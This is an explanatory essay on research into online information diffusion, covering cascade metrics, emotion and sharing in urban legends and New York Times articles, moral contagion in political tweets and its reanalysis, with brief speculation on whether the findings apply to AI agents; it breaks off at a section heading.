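# What makes online content spread, and whether the findings hold for AI agents

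## How spread is measured, and what it would mean for spread to beat accuracy

Researchers who study information diffusion ask why people pass on some messages and not others. Psychologists collected wartime rumours in the 1940s, folklorists catalogued urban legends, and in 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, by analogy with genes. Social media later gave researchers a time-stamped record of who reposted what. Their best-known findings are that people share emotional, moralised and novel content more than other content, and that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter.

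Those findings concern people, but AI agents now also pass messages to one another. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that acts over several steps, using tools, memory or messages to others. For example, one agent may summarise a document for a second, which posts the summary where a hundred more will read it.

A message's transmissibility is how likely the people or agents who receive it are to pass it on, and its accuracy is whether its content is true. The two do not necessarily go together, and the common worry is that messages that spread well crowd out accurate ones. Sharing a message also does not imply believing it, since people share jokes and claims that outrage them. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi warn in *Misinformation on Misinformation* against treating the volume of engagement as a measure of how many people believe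 something.

### What researchers count

The basic unit is the share, such as a forwarded email, a retweet on Twitter, or a repost on X (Twitter's name since 2023). An original post and all the reshares that descend from it form a cascade, which researchers draw as a tree with the original at the root. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* gives a small example in which eight people retweet a post, four of them directly from the original, and the longest chain runs through three retweets. The cascade's size is eight (nine for researchers who also count the original) and its depth is three. Its breadth, the largest number of reshares at any one depth, is four, because the other four retweets are split between depths two and three.

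Depth can mislead, since one long straggling chain makes a cascade deep even if nearly everyone copied the original directly. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, therefore proposed the average distance between all pairs of posts in the tree:

$$\nu(T) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the number of posts and $d_{ij}$ the number of steps between posts $i$ and $j$. For nine posts, a pure broadcast (eight people copying one original) scores about 1.8, and a single-file chain scores 3.3. A large broadcast never gets above 2, while a large branching cascade keeps climbing.

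They then applied the measure to about a billion cascades of links on Twitter from 2011 and 2012. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts. About 99% of postings were originals or direct reshares of them, and only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Even the largest image and video cascades, with 10,000 reposts or more, had a median score below 3. Popular things on Twitter mostly got popular because somebody with many followers posted them, rather than through long chains of reshares.

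Spread can also be measured by speed, such as how long a cascade takes to reach its hundredth reshare, and by lifetime, the time between the original post and the last reshare. *Online propagation of emotions* (Nouri, Saraf and colleagues, 2025) studied more than a million tweets and retweets that followed four celebrity suicides. It found that angry tweets spread quickly but for a short time, while joyful tweets spread slowly but for longer. Tweets expressing disgust did well on size, speed and lifetime. A claim that some emotion "spreads more" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

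Share counts are fairly reliable, but the shape of a cascade is partly guesswork, because platforms usually credit every reshare to the original poster and researchers have to infer who copied whom. Goel and colleagues assigned each uncredited repost to the followed account that had posted the item most recently. On retweets whose source they knew, this rule picked the right account 79% of the time. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) adds that larger cascades leave more room for error. Bigger cascades also tend to be deeper and broader, so Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, argue that researchers should compare only cascades of equal size. This correction removes nearly all the difference in shape between true and false news on Twitter.

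### Sharing rates and audiences

A raw share count mixes transmissibility with exposure, the number of people or agents who saw the message:

shares = exposure × transmissibility

If a million people see one post and 500 share it, while 10,000 people see another and 200 share it, the first has more shares but the second is forty times as transmissible (2% against 0.05%). A post's exposure depends on how many followers its author has, when it was posted, and how the platform ranks its feed. Most large platforms use some form of engagement ranking, ordering posts by predicted clicks, replies and shares, so a post that collects shares early is shown to more people. A modest difference in transmissibility can then become a large difference in share counts.

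For most of Twitter's history, outsiders could not separate how often a post was seen from how often it was shared, because the company published retweet counts but not view counts. Public view counts began on 15 December 2022, according to *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023). Researchers whose data is older or lacks view counts have to estimate views. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) relies on a reasonable guess that each user sees a fixed number of posts plus a further number for every retweet they made in the previous period, and fits both numbers to the data.

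View counts, where available, change how we interpret a fall in reposts. Community Notes are short corrections that X's users write and X attaches to a post once raters with differing perspectives find them helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each of 6,757 posts that received notes with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, new reposts fell by 46% but new views fell by only 13.5%, so reposts per new view fell by about 38%. The notes reduced reposts mainly by making viewers less likely to repost, and only secondarily by reducing views.

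### Observing and experimenting

Most large studies of spread are observational, meaning researchers collect what people posted and look for patterns. If angry tweets get more retweets, anger may be the cause, but accounts with many followers may also post more angry tweets, or angry tweets may cluster around big news. Statistical controls help only with the factors researchers measured. Friends also resemble each other, so two connected people may post the same link without either having influenced the other.

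Randomised studies assign messages to people by chance, so the groups differ on average only in the message they see. *Product diffusion through on-demand information-seeking behaviour* describes a field study in which researchers gave information about a new product to randomly chosen people and tracked its spread through unique voucher codes. Laboratory experiments are easier to run, but they often record what people say they would share rather than what they actually share.

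Randomised experiments can mismeasure spread in a network because people in the two groups follow each other. In an experiment by X, users who saw notes liked and reposted misleading posts 25 to 34% less than users who did not. Slaughter and colleagues point out that this figure describes individual decisions and not the effect on total spread. When users who are shown notes don't repost something, some users in the other group never see it.

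### Emotion against information in urban legends

In 1919 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether an idea wins acceptance in the market. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001), an early experimental study, compares two accounts of how ideas win that acceptance. Informational selection holds that people pass on stories that are plausible or useful, or that carry a moral, while emotional selection holds that they pass on stories that provoke an emotion most listeners share. The researchers chose to study disgust, partly because it is less obvious that anyone would want to spread it.

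The main experiment used 12 urban legends drawn at random from a collection of 76, each written in a mild, a middle and a strong version. In the mild version of one, a man notices a dead rat in his soda bottle before drinking. In the middle version he finds it halfway through, and in the strong one he has already swallowed pieces. Forty-two Duke University students each read all 12 stories at a single strength and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to pass each one on. The averages were 2.6 for mild, 2.7 for middle and 3.4 for strong, and only the strong versions differed reliably from the rest. Students also found the strong versions less believable, with their average rating of whether the story could happen falling from 4.4 to 3.7.

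In the same data, though, students were also more willing to pass on stories they found plausible, and this effect was about as large as the effect of strong disgust. Heath later told Stanford Magazine, in *Legendary Subjects*, that legends are "selected not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons", which overstates these results. The rewriting raised surprise, anger and sadness as well as disgust, and the researchers could adjust for these only statistically. The study also measured students' stated willingness to share, not actual sharing. A companion study came closer to behaviour by counting how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each story. Each additional disgusting element raised the chance of a further listing by about 20%, and plausibility made no reliable difference.

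Two gaps matter more for the larger question. The students rated how plausible the stories seemed, which doesn't measure whether they were true. Each student also saw only one version of each story, so the experiment could not show a disgusting version displacing a milder one.

### Four steps in the claim

The claim that transmissibility outcompetes accuracy contains four separate claims, and evidence for one of them is often presented as evidence for all.

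1. Some trait of messages, such as disgust or novelty, raises sharing.
2. False messages have more of that trait than true ones.
3. The false version displaces the true one.
4. The same holds when the copiers are AI agents.

Heath and colleagues tested step 1 and addressed step 2 only in passing. Step 2 can fail even when step 1 holds, since a true report of an atrocity may be more disgusting than any legend. Step 2 also depends on which messages a researcher counts as false, and Altay and colleagues think the claim that falsehoods travel faster depends largely on such definitions.

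Step 3 is the one people most often skip. A false story may grow faster than its correction while the correction still reaches everyone it would have reached anyway. Displacement requires the two to compete for something scarce, such as a place in the feed or a reader's willingness to change their mind. *Combating fake news by empowering fact-checked news spread via topology-based interventions* (2021) simulates one way this could work. False news starts one round ahead, and anyone whose uptake of it passes a threshold can no longer take up the true version. Displacement is therefore built into the simulation's rules. To show that it happens in practice, a researcher would need evidence that fewer people receive or accept the true version when the false one is circulating, which a count of false shares cannot provide.

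On step 4, Heath and colleagues suggest that people may pass on emotional stories because they enjoy the emotion or bond over it. An AI agent has no evident use for either, but language models learn from text that people wrote and may reproduce people's preferences without people's reasons. The human results therefore support little more than a guess about agents, and testing it requires an experiment on agents.

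### A worked example

Take a true and a false version of one story. Each share shows the story to 100 people. Of those who see the true version 1.0% pass it on, and of those who see the false version 1.1%. Every true share then leads on average to one new share and every false share to 1.1. In the tenth round the true version still gets one new share, and the false version gets

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

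A 10% edge in transmissibility has become a 160% edge in new shares. (Adding up all shares since the start, originals included, gives 18.5 against 11, a less dramatic ratio of 1.7.)

If a fraction $d$ of would-be sharers check the false version and drop it, its advantage disappears when $1.1 \times (1 - d) = 1.0$, which happens when $d$ is about 9%. The 25 to 34% reduction in X's experiment is well above that. But whether checking helps depends on its timing. In the data of Slaughter and colleagues, notes that appeared within about 12 hours of posting cut a post's total reposts by 25%, while notes that took longer than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%.

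The model does not include displacement. The true version gains one new share per round regardless of the false one, although its portion of new shares falls from a half to 28%. The calculation therefore supports the claim that the false version grows faster, but provides no evidence about step 3.

The example also assumes a convenient audience size. With 100 viewers per share, the average number of new shares each share produces (epidemiologists' reproduction number, $r$) is about 1, where small differences compound. Goel and colleagues found that an $r$ of about 0.5 best fit Twitter. If the audience is halved to 50, $r$ is 0.5 for the true version and 0.55 for the false one. Both soon die out, after an average of 2.0 and 2.2 total posts, so the false version's advantage stays at about 10%.

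The model also leaves out chance and differences in audience size. If 100 people see the false story and each has a 1.1% chance of sharing it, there is a one-in-three probability that nobody does. An account with a million followers exposes as many people in one post as 10,000 of the model's shares. The model has no feed ranking, which could widen a small advantage, and no overlap between audiences, which would slow both versions down as people met the story a second time. It also holds sharing rates constant as the story moves away from its first, presumably most interested, readers. That assumption may be more reasonable than it looks, because *Cascades* (2017) reports that Twitter users engaged with retweeted posts at least about as often as with posts written by the accounts they followed.

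Finally, the checkers in the example never drop a true story. If they dropped 5% of true stories, the false version would keep an advantage until they caught nearly 14% of the shares it would otherwise get.

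## Emotion and the New York Times "most emailed" list

When each share leads to about one more, a 10% difference in sharing can make one story spread much further than another, and emotion is a plausible cause of such a difference. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) provides the best-known evidence from real readers. It examined which New York Times articles made the newspaper's list of the 25 most emailed in the past day.

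Berger and Milkman expected positive articles to do better than negative ones, because people like to be known for sharing good news. They also expected arousal (how activated an emotion makes a person) to matter separately from valence (whether the emotion is positive or negative). Anger and anxiety are negative with high arousal, awe is positive with high arousal, and sadness is negative with low arousal. If only valence mattered, angry and sad articles should both do badly.

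Their program visited the newspaper's home page every 15 minutes from 30 August to 30 November 2008 and recorded 6,956 articles, of which 20% reached the list. The researchers could therefore compare the articles that reached the list with those that didn't. This isn't possible in studies that record only what people passed on. If people in those studies mention more good news than bad, they may simply come across more of it.

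### Scoring the articles

A program called LIWC counted words from a list of 7,630 that human readers had classed as positive or negative. Positivity was the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative words, and emotionality was the sum of the two. In the average article, about 7.4% of the words were emotional, and the percentage of positive words was about one point higher than the percentage of negative words.

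The researchers had no automated way to score specific emotions, so they gave a random sample of 2,566 articles to human coders who did not know the hypotheses. Three people rated each article for anger on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and other groups of three did the same for awe, anxiety, sadness, surprise, interest and practical usefulness. "What Red Ink? Wall Street Paid Hefty Bonuses" scored high on anger, and "Rare Treatment Is Reported to Cure AIDS Patient" scored high on awe. The researchers gave uncoded articles the average score.

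Most of the articles were fairly calm, with average ratings of 1.47 for anger and 1.31 for sadness on a five-point scale. The researchers report the effect of anger per standard deviation, and one standard deviation was only half a point.

### What predicted a place on the list

Berger and Milkman fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event from several predictors at once:

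$$P(\text{list}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_t + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for each day $t$, each $x$ is a characteristic of the article, and each $\beta$ is that characteristic's estimated effect. The controls included the hours an article spent in each of seven regions of the home page, its section and page in the printed paper, and the time of day it appeared online. They also included its length and reading difficulty, and its author's gender and fame (the number of Google hits for the author's name). The model also included usefulness, interest and surprise, so the emotion estimates compare articles that coders rated about equally on all three.

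| One standard deviation more | Coefficient | Coefficient with topic controls | Chance of reaching the list, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.38 | 0.29 | 26.8% |
| Awe | 0.34 | 0.30 | 26.0% |
| Anxiety | 0.24 | 0.21 | 24.1% |
| Sadness | −0.17 | −0.12 | 17.4% |
| Positivity | 0.16 | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| Usefulness | 0.34 | 0.18 | 26.0% |
| Interest | 0.29 | 0.31 | 25.0% |
| Surprise | 0.16 | 0.24 | 22.7% |

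The last column is calculated from the first set of coefficients. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. For anger, multiplying those odds by $e^{0.38}$ gives 0.366, or a chance of 26.8%. This 34% rise in the chance is the figure people usually quote from the study. Berger and Milkman call it a rise in the odds, but the odds rise by 46%. Their other headline figures are +30% for awe, +21% for anxiety and −16% for sadness. The sadness figure matches the change in odds, while the chance falls by about 13%.

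By their estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in anger raised an article's chance of making the list about as much as 2.9 extra hours as the lead story on the website. The effects of anger, awe and anxiety remained after they controlled for 20 topic areas, so the pattern isn't just a result of readers emailing more science stories. The sadness effect shrank to −0.12 and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Disgust, which Heath and colleagues had found helps urban legends spread, made no difference, but the New York Times publishes little disgusting content.

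The positivity result is weaker than its fame suggests. An increase of one standard deviation in positivity, a net gain of roughly 19 positive words in an article of average length, raised the chance of making the list by 13%. Positivity alone explained almost none of the variation in which articles made the list. Articles with more negative words also did better than neutral ones, but by less than articles with more positive words.

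### Limits of a yes-or-no outcome

Berger and Milkman knew whether an article made the list but not how many times readers emailed it, and a 34% higher chance of making the list doesn't mean 34% more emails. Suppose the number of emails per article follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Raising an article's chance from 20% to 26.8% then takes a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations. That shift means 12% more emails if the number varies little between articles (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale) and 56% more if it varies a lot (a standard deviation of 2). The published data don't show which case is closer to the truth, so the study doesn't provide the sharing rate that a model of spread needs.

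An article's chance of making the list also depended on both how many people read it and how likely each reader was to email it. The researchers used hours on the home page as a stand-in for readership and had no count of how many people opened each article. Angry articles may have reached the list because each reader was more likely to email them, or because more people opened them.

The specific emotions predicted which articles made the list better than they predicted how long articles stayed on it. Among the 1,391 articles analyzed for time on the list, awe, anger, anxiety and sadness did not reliably predict the number of hours. Articles with more emotional words stayed longer. Berger and Milkman distrust this analysis because it covers only articles that were already highly shared, and because the website displayed the top ten more prominently.

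The sample comes from a single newspaper during an unusual autumn, with a banking crisis and a presidential election. Comparing articles from the same day removes the effect of busy news days, but readers may have been especially keen that season on stories that made them angry at banks. The researchers partly checked their findings against the newspaper's list of the articles that appeared in the most blogs, which they began recording halfway through the study. Emotional, positive and anger-inducing articles also did well on that list, and sad ones did badly. Useful articles, which readers liked to email, were if anything slightly less likely to make the list.

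### The arousal account and its experiments

Berger and Milkman's explanation is that arousal readies people to act. Earlier experiments had linked it to getting up to help others and to answering offers faster in negotiations. Sharing an article is also an action, so people should share content more when it arouses them, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Sadness lowers arousal, so it should make people share less.

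They tested this in three small experiments, each with two versions of one story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to share it, and how active, "fired up" and energetic they felt.

- Amusement (49 people). Jimmy Dean, a sausage brand, hires a new spokesman, who is either a farmer or a rabbi. Willingness to share was 2.92 for the farmer and 3.97 for the rabbi, and arousal rose from 2.92 to 3.73.
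- Anger (45 people). United Airlines baggage handlers damage a band's guitars, and the airline either offers to help pay or refuses. Willingness to share was 3.37 when it offered and 5.71 when it refused, and arousal rose from 3.00 to 4.48.
- Sadness (47 people). A woman relearns how to use her injured hands after either a fall down the office stairs or the September 11 attacks. Willingness to share was 3.80 for the fall and 2.39 for the attacks, and arousal fell from 3.89 to 2.75.

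The sadness experiment is the most informative of these because participants were much less willing to share the September 11 version than the one it was compared with. If the rabbi and guitar versions had done better simply because they were better stories, the September 11 version should have done better too.

The evidence for arousal as the cause is thinner. In each experiment the researchers ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a manipulation affects sharing through a third variable. Arousal was a significant mediator each time, though only barely in the anger experiment (p = .05). But the researchers changed the story and only measured arousal, so any other difference between the versions could have affected both the arousal and sharing ratings. An airline that refuses to pay gives people a practical reason to warn their friends, and some people may feel that emailing a story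 about a stranger's September 11 injuries is in poor taste. With one pair of stories per emotion and about 23 readers per version, the experiments can't rule out such explanations.

A cleaner test raises arousal without changing the content. *Arousal increases social transmission of information*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarises a 2011 paper in which Berger did this. In one experiment with 40 students, those who jogged in place before having the chance to email a news article were more likely to send it. An experiment with 93 people and emotional videos also suggested that arousal increases sharing.

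The jogging result has not held up. Prowten, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?*, repeated the same arousal manipulation with 111 students and then with 160. In both studies, aroused students were no more willing to share articles. The replications asked about social media where Berger had used email, but the theory that arousal increases sharing by readying the body to act gives no reason for that difference to matter. The replications leave open whether arousal caused by the article itself makes people share it. But they remove the best evidence that arousal alone is enough, so the New York Times results need another explanation or a narrower version of this one.

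### Other news sites, tweets and a meta-analysis

The closest follow-ups to the newspaper study change the outlet, the measure of emotion or the kind of share. *Deep Feelings* (Guerini and Staiano, 2015) used articles whose readers had clicked a button to say how the article made them feel: 53,226 from Rappler, an English-language news site, and 12,437 from the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. On Rappler, articles that inspired or angered readers drew more tweets than articles that saddened them, much as Berger and Milkman would predict. In the Italian data, sadness was the strongest predictor of Google+ shares and the second strongest predictor of tweets, after annoyance. Guerini and Staiano conclude that arousal alone cannot explain sharing.

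However, their coefficients need careful interpretation. On Rappler, every emotion was associated with more tweets, and so were votes for "don't care", which had a larger coefficient than sadness (0.30 against 0.24). The likely reason is that articles with any votes had more readers.

In *Emotions and virality*, Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack (2022) had university students rate the emotion that 3,214 tweets by five Austrian party leaders seemed meant to evoke. High arousal predicted 17% more retweets (incidence rate ratio 1.17), and negative valence predicted 12% fewer (0.88). Of the replications, this one is the most favorable to the original finding, but it provides little evidence about sadness because only 100 tweets were sad and 83% of the low-arousal group expressed contentment or gratitude. Sad tweets averaged 27.9 retweets and angry ones 26.9.

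*Are Emotion-Expressing Messages More Shared on Social Media?* (Chen, Yan and Leach, 2022) pooled 19 studies of health and crisis messages. The correlation between expressing emotion and being shared was .09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in sharing. It was .123 in studies of positive messages and .044 in studies of negative ones. It averaged .035 in studies that analysed every message they retrieved and .210 in those that picked messages non-randomly. Chen and colleagues suspect this gap is partly because the studies with fuller samples mostly recorded sharing as yes or no. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with weak results seem to be missing, so the true correlation may be below .09.

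The literature disagrees most about valence. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) matched 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites against 579 million Facebook and Twitter posts. Users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. This is the reverse of the New York Times result, and the effect is far larger.

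The results may conflict because the recipients differ. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* cites research in which people share positive material more with close ties and negative material more with weak ones. When Berger and Milkman asked 343 New York Times readers with whom they had last shared an article, 82% named a friend or relative, whereas a Twitter audience consists largely of weaker ties. Or the positive-negative scale may be too crude to give a stable answer. In research described in the University of Maryland's *Tracking Emotions on Social Media to Predict Which Posts Go Viral*, specific emotions, such as anger, pride or amusement, predicted sharing more accurately than how positive or negative a post was.

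### Negative headlines and clicks

The strongest causal evidence on valence concerns clicks. The website Upworthy, known for its clickbait, routinely showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They registered their hypotheses before they received the main data. For one story about a spoof agency, 0.65% of viewers clicked on a headline with the negative words "fake" and "ridiculous", compared with 0.41% for one with the positive words "favorite" and "laughed".

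Such gaps are much larger than the average effect. In a typical 15-word headline, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 viewers.

Arousal doesn't explain these results either. Words linked to sadness raised clicks, words linked to fear and joy lowered them, and anger words had no detectable effect. Moral words, which other researchers have tied to wider spread on social media, lowered clicks.

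Robertson and colleagues point out that a click is private, whereas sharing is public and affects a person's reputation. Someone may read about a disaster out of curiosity and still not want to be the one who sends it to their mother. The two decisions also come at different moments. A visitor clicks on the strength of a headline, and a reader who shares has usually had the chance to see the article. The two rates multiply:

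shares per viewer = click rate × share rate among those who click

If a negative word raises clicks by 2.3%, a 2.2% fall in the share rate among those who click is enough to leave total shares unchanged. Both findings about valence could therefore be true of the same readers.

The studies also made different comparisons. Robertson and colleagues changed the headline on the same story, while Berger and Milkman compared different stories by the words in their full text. An uplifting story can have a gloomy headline, and that was probably common on Upworthy, which marketed itself as a positive outlet. The private-public distinction can't be the whole explanation, because Watson and colleagues found a preference for negative articles in public sharing too.

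### Where this leaves the four steps

Berger and Milkman's study supports step 1, the claim that some trait of messages raises sharing, for anger, awe and anxiety among one newspaper's readers. The evidence on sadness is less certain, and the effect of valence (how positive or negative an article is) is still disputed.

The study does not test step 2, that false messages have more of the trait. Every article came from the same newsroom, and nobody sorted them by accuracy. Useful articles did about as well as awe-inspiring ones, and an article often has to be accurate to be useful, so the same readers may have favored accuracy to some extent.

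On step 3, displacement, articles do at least compete for the list's 25 places, and a new entry pushes out an old one. But an article about Wall Street bonuses that pushes out one about chickens in Harlem has not displaced a true account of the same events.

Step 4, about AI agents, depends partly on why people share. If bodily arousal made people share, there would be little reason to expect the same of a language model, which has no body. The failed replications of the jogging experiment weaken that argument, but they are not evidence that agents favour emotional messages.

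## Moral and emotional words in political tweets

Moral words lowered the click rate of Upworthy's headlines, but they are thought to increase retweets, mostly because of one study of American political arguments. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They estimated that each additional moral-emotional word (a word that expresses both a moral judgement and an emotion, such as "hate") raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20%. They named this pattern "moral contagion".

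### Three lists of words

The researchers built their measure from two older word lists. One was the emotional vocabulary of LIWC, the program Berger and Milkman used on newspaper articles. The other came from research on how the moral concerns of liberals and conservatives differ. The researchers classed the 159 words on both lists as moral-emotional, the 329 only on the moral list (such as "duty") as moral, and the 819 only on the emotional list (such as "fear") as emotional. A program then counted the words of each kind in every tweet.

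In a pilot study, 50 people looked at unlabelled sets of words from the three lists, and 76% picked the moral-emotional set as the best combination of morality and emotion. But they judged the words out of context, and the counting program ignores context too. One of Brady and colleagues' examples of a moral-emotional tweet begins "Fighting #climatechange is fighting hunger", a fairly mild slogan that probably qualifies because "fight" is on both lists.

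### What "20% per word" means

The researchers fitted a regression in which each word multiplies the expected number of retweets:

$$\ln(\text{expected retweets}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 E + \beta_3 B + \text{controls}$$

Here $M$, $E$ and $B$ are the numbers of purely moral, purely emotional and moral-emotional words in the tweet. The controls include the author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet contained a link, image or video. Because the left side is a logarithm, one more moral-emotional word multiplies the expected count by $e^{\beta_3}$, the incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1.20 corresponds to a $\beta_3$ of about 0.18. The researchers used negative binomial regression, which allows for the very uneven counts typical of retweets.

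If an account's tweets average 2 retweets when they contain no moral-emotional words, the model predicts an average of 2.4 with one such word, 2.88 with two and 3.46 with three. About 70% of the tweets in the study got no retweets. For an account that averages 0.5 retweets, including one such word in each tweet would add roughly one retweet for every ten tweets.

A 20% higher retweet count can result from a smaller rise in each reader's chance of sharing, because retweets of retweets count too. If each share leads on average to 0.5 new ones, the value that best fit Goel and colleagues' data, an original tweet collects 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or 1 retweet in total. Raising the total to 1.2 requires each share to lead to 0.545 new ones, so each reader's chance of sharing has to rise by only 9%. If every retweet came directly from the author's own followers, that chance would have to rise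 by the full 20%. Both calculations assume that the tweets being compared have equally large audiences, which the researchers could adjust for only through follower counts.

### Results by topic

| Topic | Tweets | Got at least one retweet | Ratio per moral word | Ratio per emotional word | Ratio per moral-emotional word (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 30% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 (1.14–1.23) |
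| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 23% | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 29% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 (1.22–1.27) |

Purely moral words made little difference. Purely emotional words predicted more retweets on two topics, but by less than moral-emotional words did.

Brady and colleagues also compared positive and negative moral-emotional words, and the results differed by topic. In tweets about climate change, each negative word predicted 31% more retweets, while positive words made no clear difference (3% more). In tweets about same-sex marriage, most of which were celebratory, each positive word predicted 92% more retweets and each negative word 13% fewer. People seem to pass on whichever tone suits the conversation, which may help explain why the newspaper and social media findings differ on whether positive or negative content spreads more.

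Anger was also associated with more sharing on climate change but less on same-sex marriage. Only sadness had a consistent association across topics, with less sharing on each (average ratio 0.73), which agrees with Berger and Milkman's result for emailed articles.

### Spread within and between political camps

The researchers estimated each user's politics from Twitter's follower network. They then counted retweets by users on the tweet author's political side separately from retweets by users on the other side.

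The retweet rate for moral-emotional language was higher within the tweet author's own political side than on the other side, by an estimated 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change. The gun control result was barely significant (p = .049). For same-sex marriage the estimate was 10%, but its interval ran from 39% lower to 98% higher, which is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Dropping verified accounts, or the 20% of tweet authors closest to the political centre, hardly changed the results.

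If moral-emotional wording mainly prompts retweets from people who already agree with the message, many of the extra retweets will reach overlapping audiences, and the message will run out of new readers sooner than the 20% figure suggests. The researchers drew a different implication, that such language may contribute to echo chambers and polarisation.

On climate change, the same-side advantage was also larger among conservatives than among liberals. The same team later studied political leaders and found that moral-emotional messages spread especially well for conservatives in 2016, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

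### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, first reran the 2017 analysis on the original data and got the same numbers. They then applied the same word lists and regression to six other collections totaling 380,471 tweets. Moral contagion should appear in those collections too if it is a general feature of political argument on Twitter.

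They also tested an implausible predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occur in a tweet. In the table, an asterisk marks a ratio that differs from 1 at the 5% significance level. The last column shows which model had the lower Akaike Information Criterion, a score that falls with better fit and rises with each extra parameter. The word model in that comparison includes all three word counts.

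| Collection | Tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per X, Y or Z | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15* | 1.08* | Words |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91* | 1.13* | Letters |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28* | 1.12* | Letters |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01* | Words |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 | 1.00 | Words |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 | 0.89* | Words |

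Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in two of the six collections and fewer in #MeToo. The letters predicted more retweets in four. When Burton and colleagues used the count of moral-emotional words without the other two word counts, the letters were the better predictor in five of the six.

Their summary, that the moral contagion model performs no better than the XYZ model, is a little too strong, because the full word model performed better in four collections. Some of the XYZ model's advantages were also small. In the election data, each letter was associated with only 1% more retweets, and that collection included only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could not show what separates a popular tweet from an ignored one. But the argument doesn't require the XYZ model to perform better in every collection, because an absurd predictor still passed the test researchers usually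 trust, finding the same effect again in new data.

### What a large sample cannot fix

A significance test measures how easily chance could produce an association of a given size. With 172,697 COVID-19 tweets, the 95% interval for the letters' association with retweets runs only from 1.07 to 1.08, so something other than chance must link the two.

Burton and colleagues mention that rare letters might catch the eye, though they doubt it. Tweet length could also explain the correlation. Longer tweets contain more Y's, so if they also get more retweets for some other reason, the letters will predict retweets. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this confounding. Burton and colleagues cite an epidemiological study in which standard regressions made acne, headaches and even height look contagious.

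A longer tweet also has more room for moral-emotional words, and Brady and colleagues did not mention length among their controls in 2017. Length would be easy to add, but nobody has a complete list of what to control for, and the result can depend on which controls are used. When Burton and colleagues added the 2017 controls, the ratio for moral-emotional words fell from 1.15 to 1.01 in the COVID-19 data but stayed at 1.27 in the Mueller data.

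Even the original data moved. Brady and colleagues had described their effect as almost identical with and without controls, but the reanalysis gave these ratios:

| Topic | With controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.17 | 1.08 (not significant) |
| Climate change | 1.24 | 1.15 |

The effect is positive in every cell, which counts in Brady and colleagues' favor, but its size depends on more than the words themselves.

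The second choice is how to handle extremely popular tweets. A tweet with 100,000 retweets is a genuine observation, and arguably the most important kind for studying virality. Excluding it is therefore harder to justify than excluding a response ten times slower than average from a reaction-time experiment, where the participant probably wasn't paying attention. But a handful of extremely popular tweets can decide the result. Suppose a study compares 1,000 tweets that contain a moral-emotional word with 1,000 that don't, and each group has 2,000 retweets in total. If a single tweet in the first group gets 400 more, the ratio between the groups rises from 1.00 to 1.20.

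Burton and colleagues ran a specification curve analysis, which fits every version of a model that a reasonable researcher might have chosen and compares the results. For their three largest collections, they varied the controls and removed either no tweets or the top 10, 100 or 1,000. In the median version, each moral-emotional word was associated with about 1.20 times as many retweets for COVID-19, 1.11 for the Mueller report and 0.98 for #MeToo. When they counted the letters X, Y and Z instead, the medians for the same collections were 1.07, 1.05 and 1.04. Depending on the collection and the version, moral-emotional words could appear to increase retweets, reduce them or make no difference.

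They wrote that moral contagion may well exist and that laboratory work seems to support it, but that large observational datasets alone cannot establish it.

### The replication and the pooled estimate

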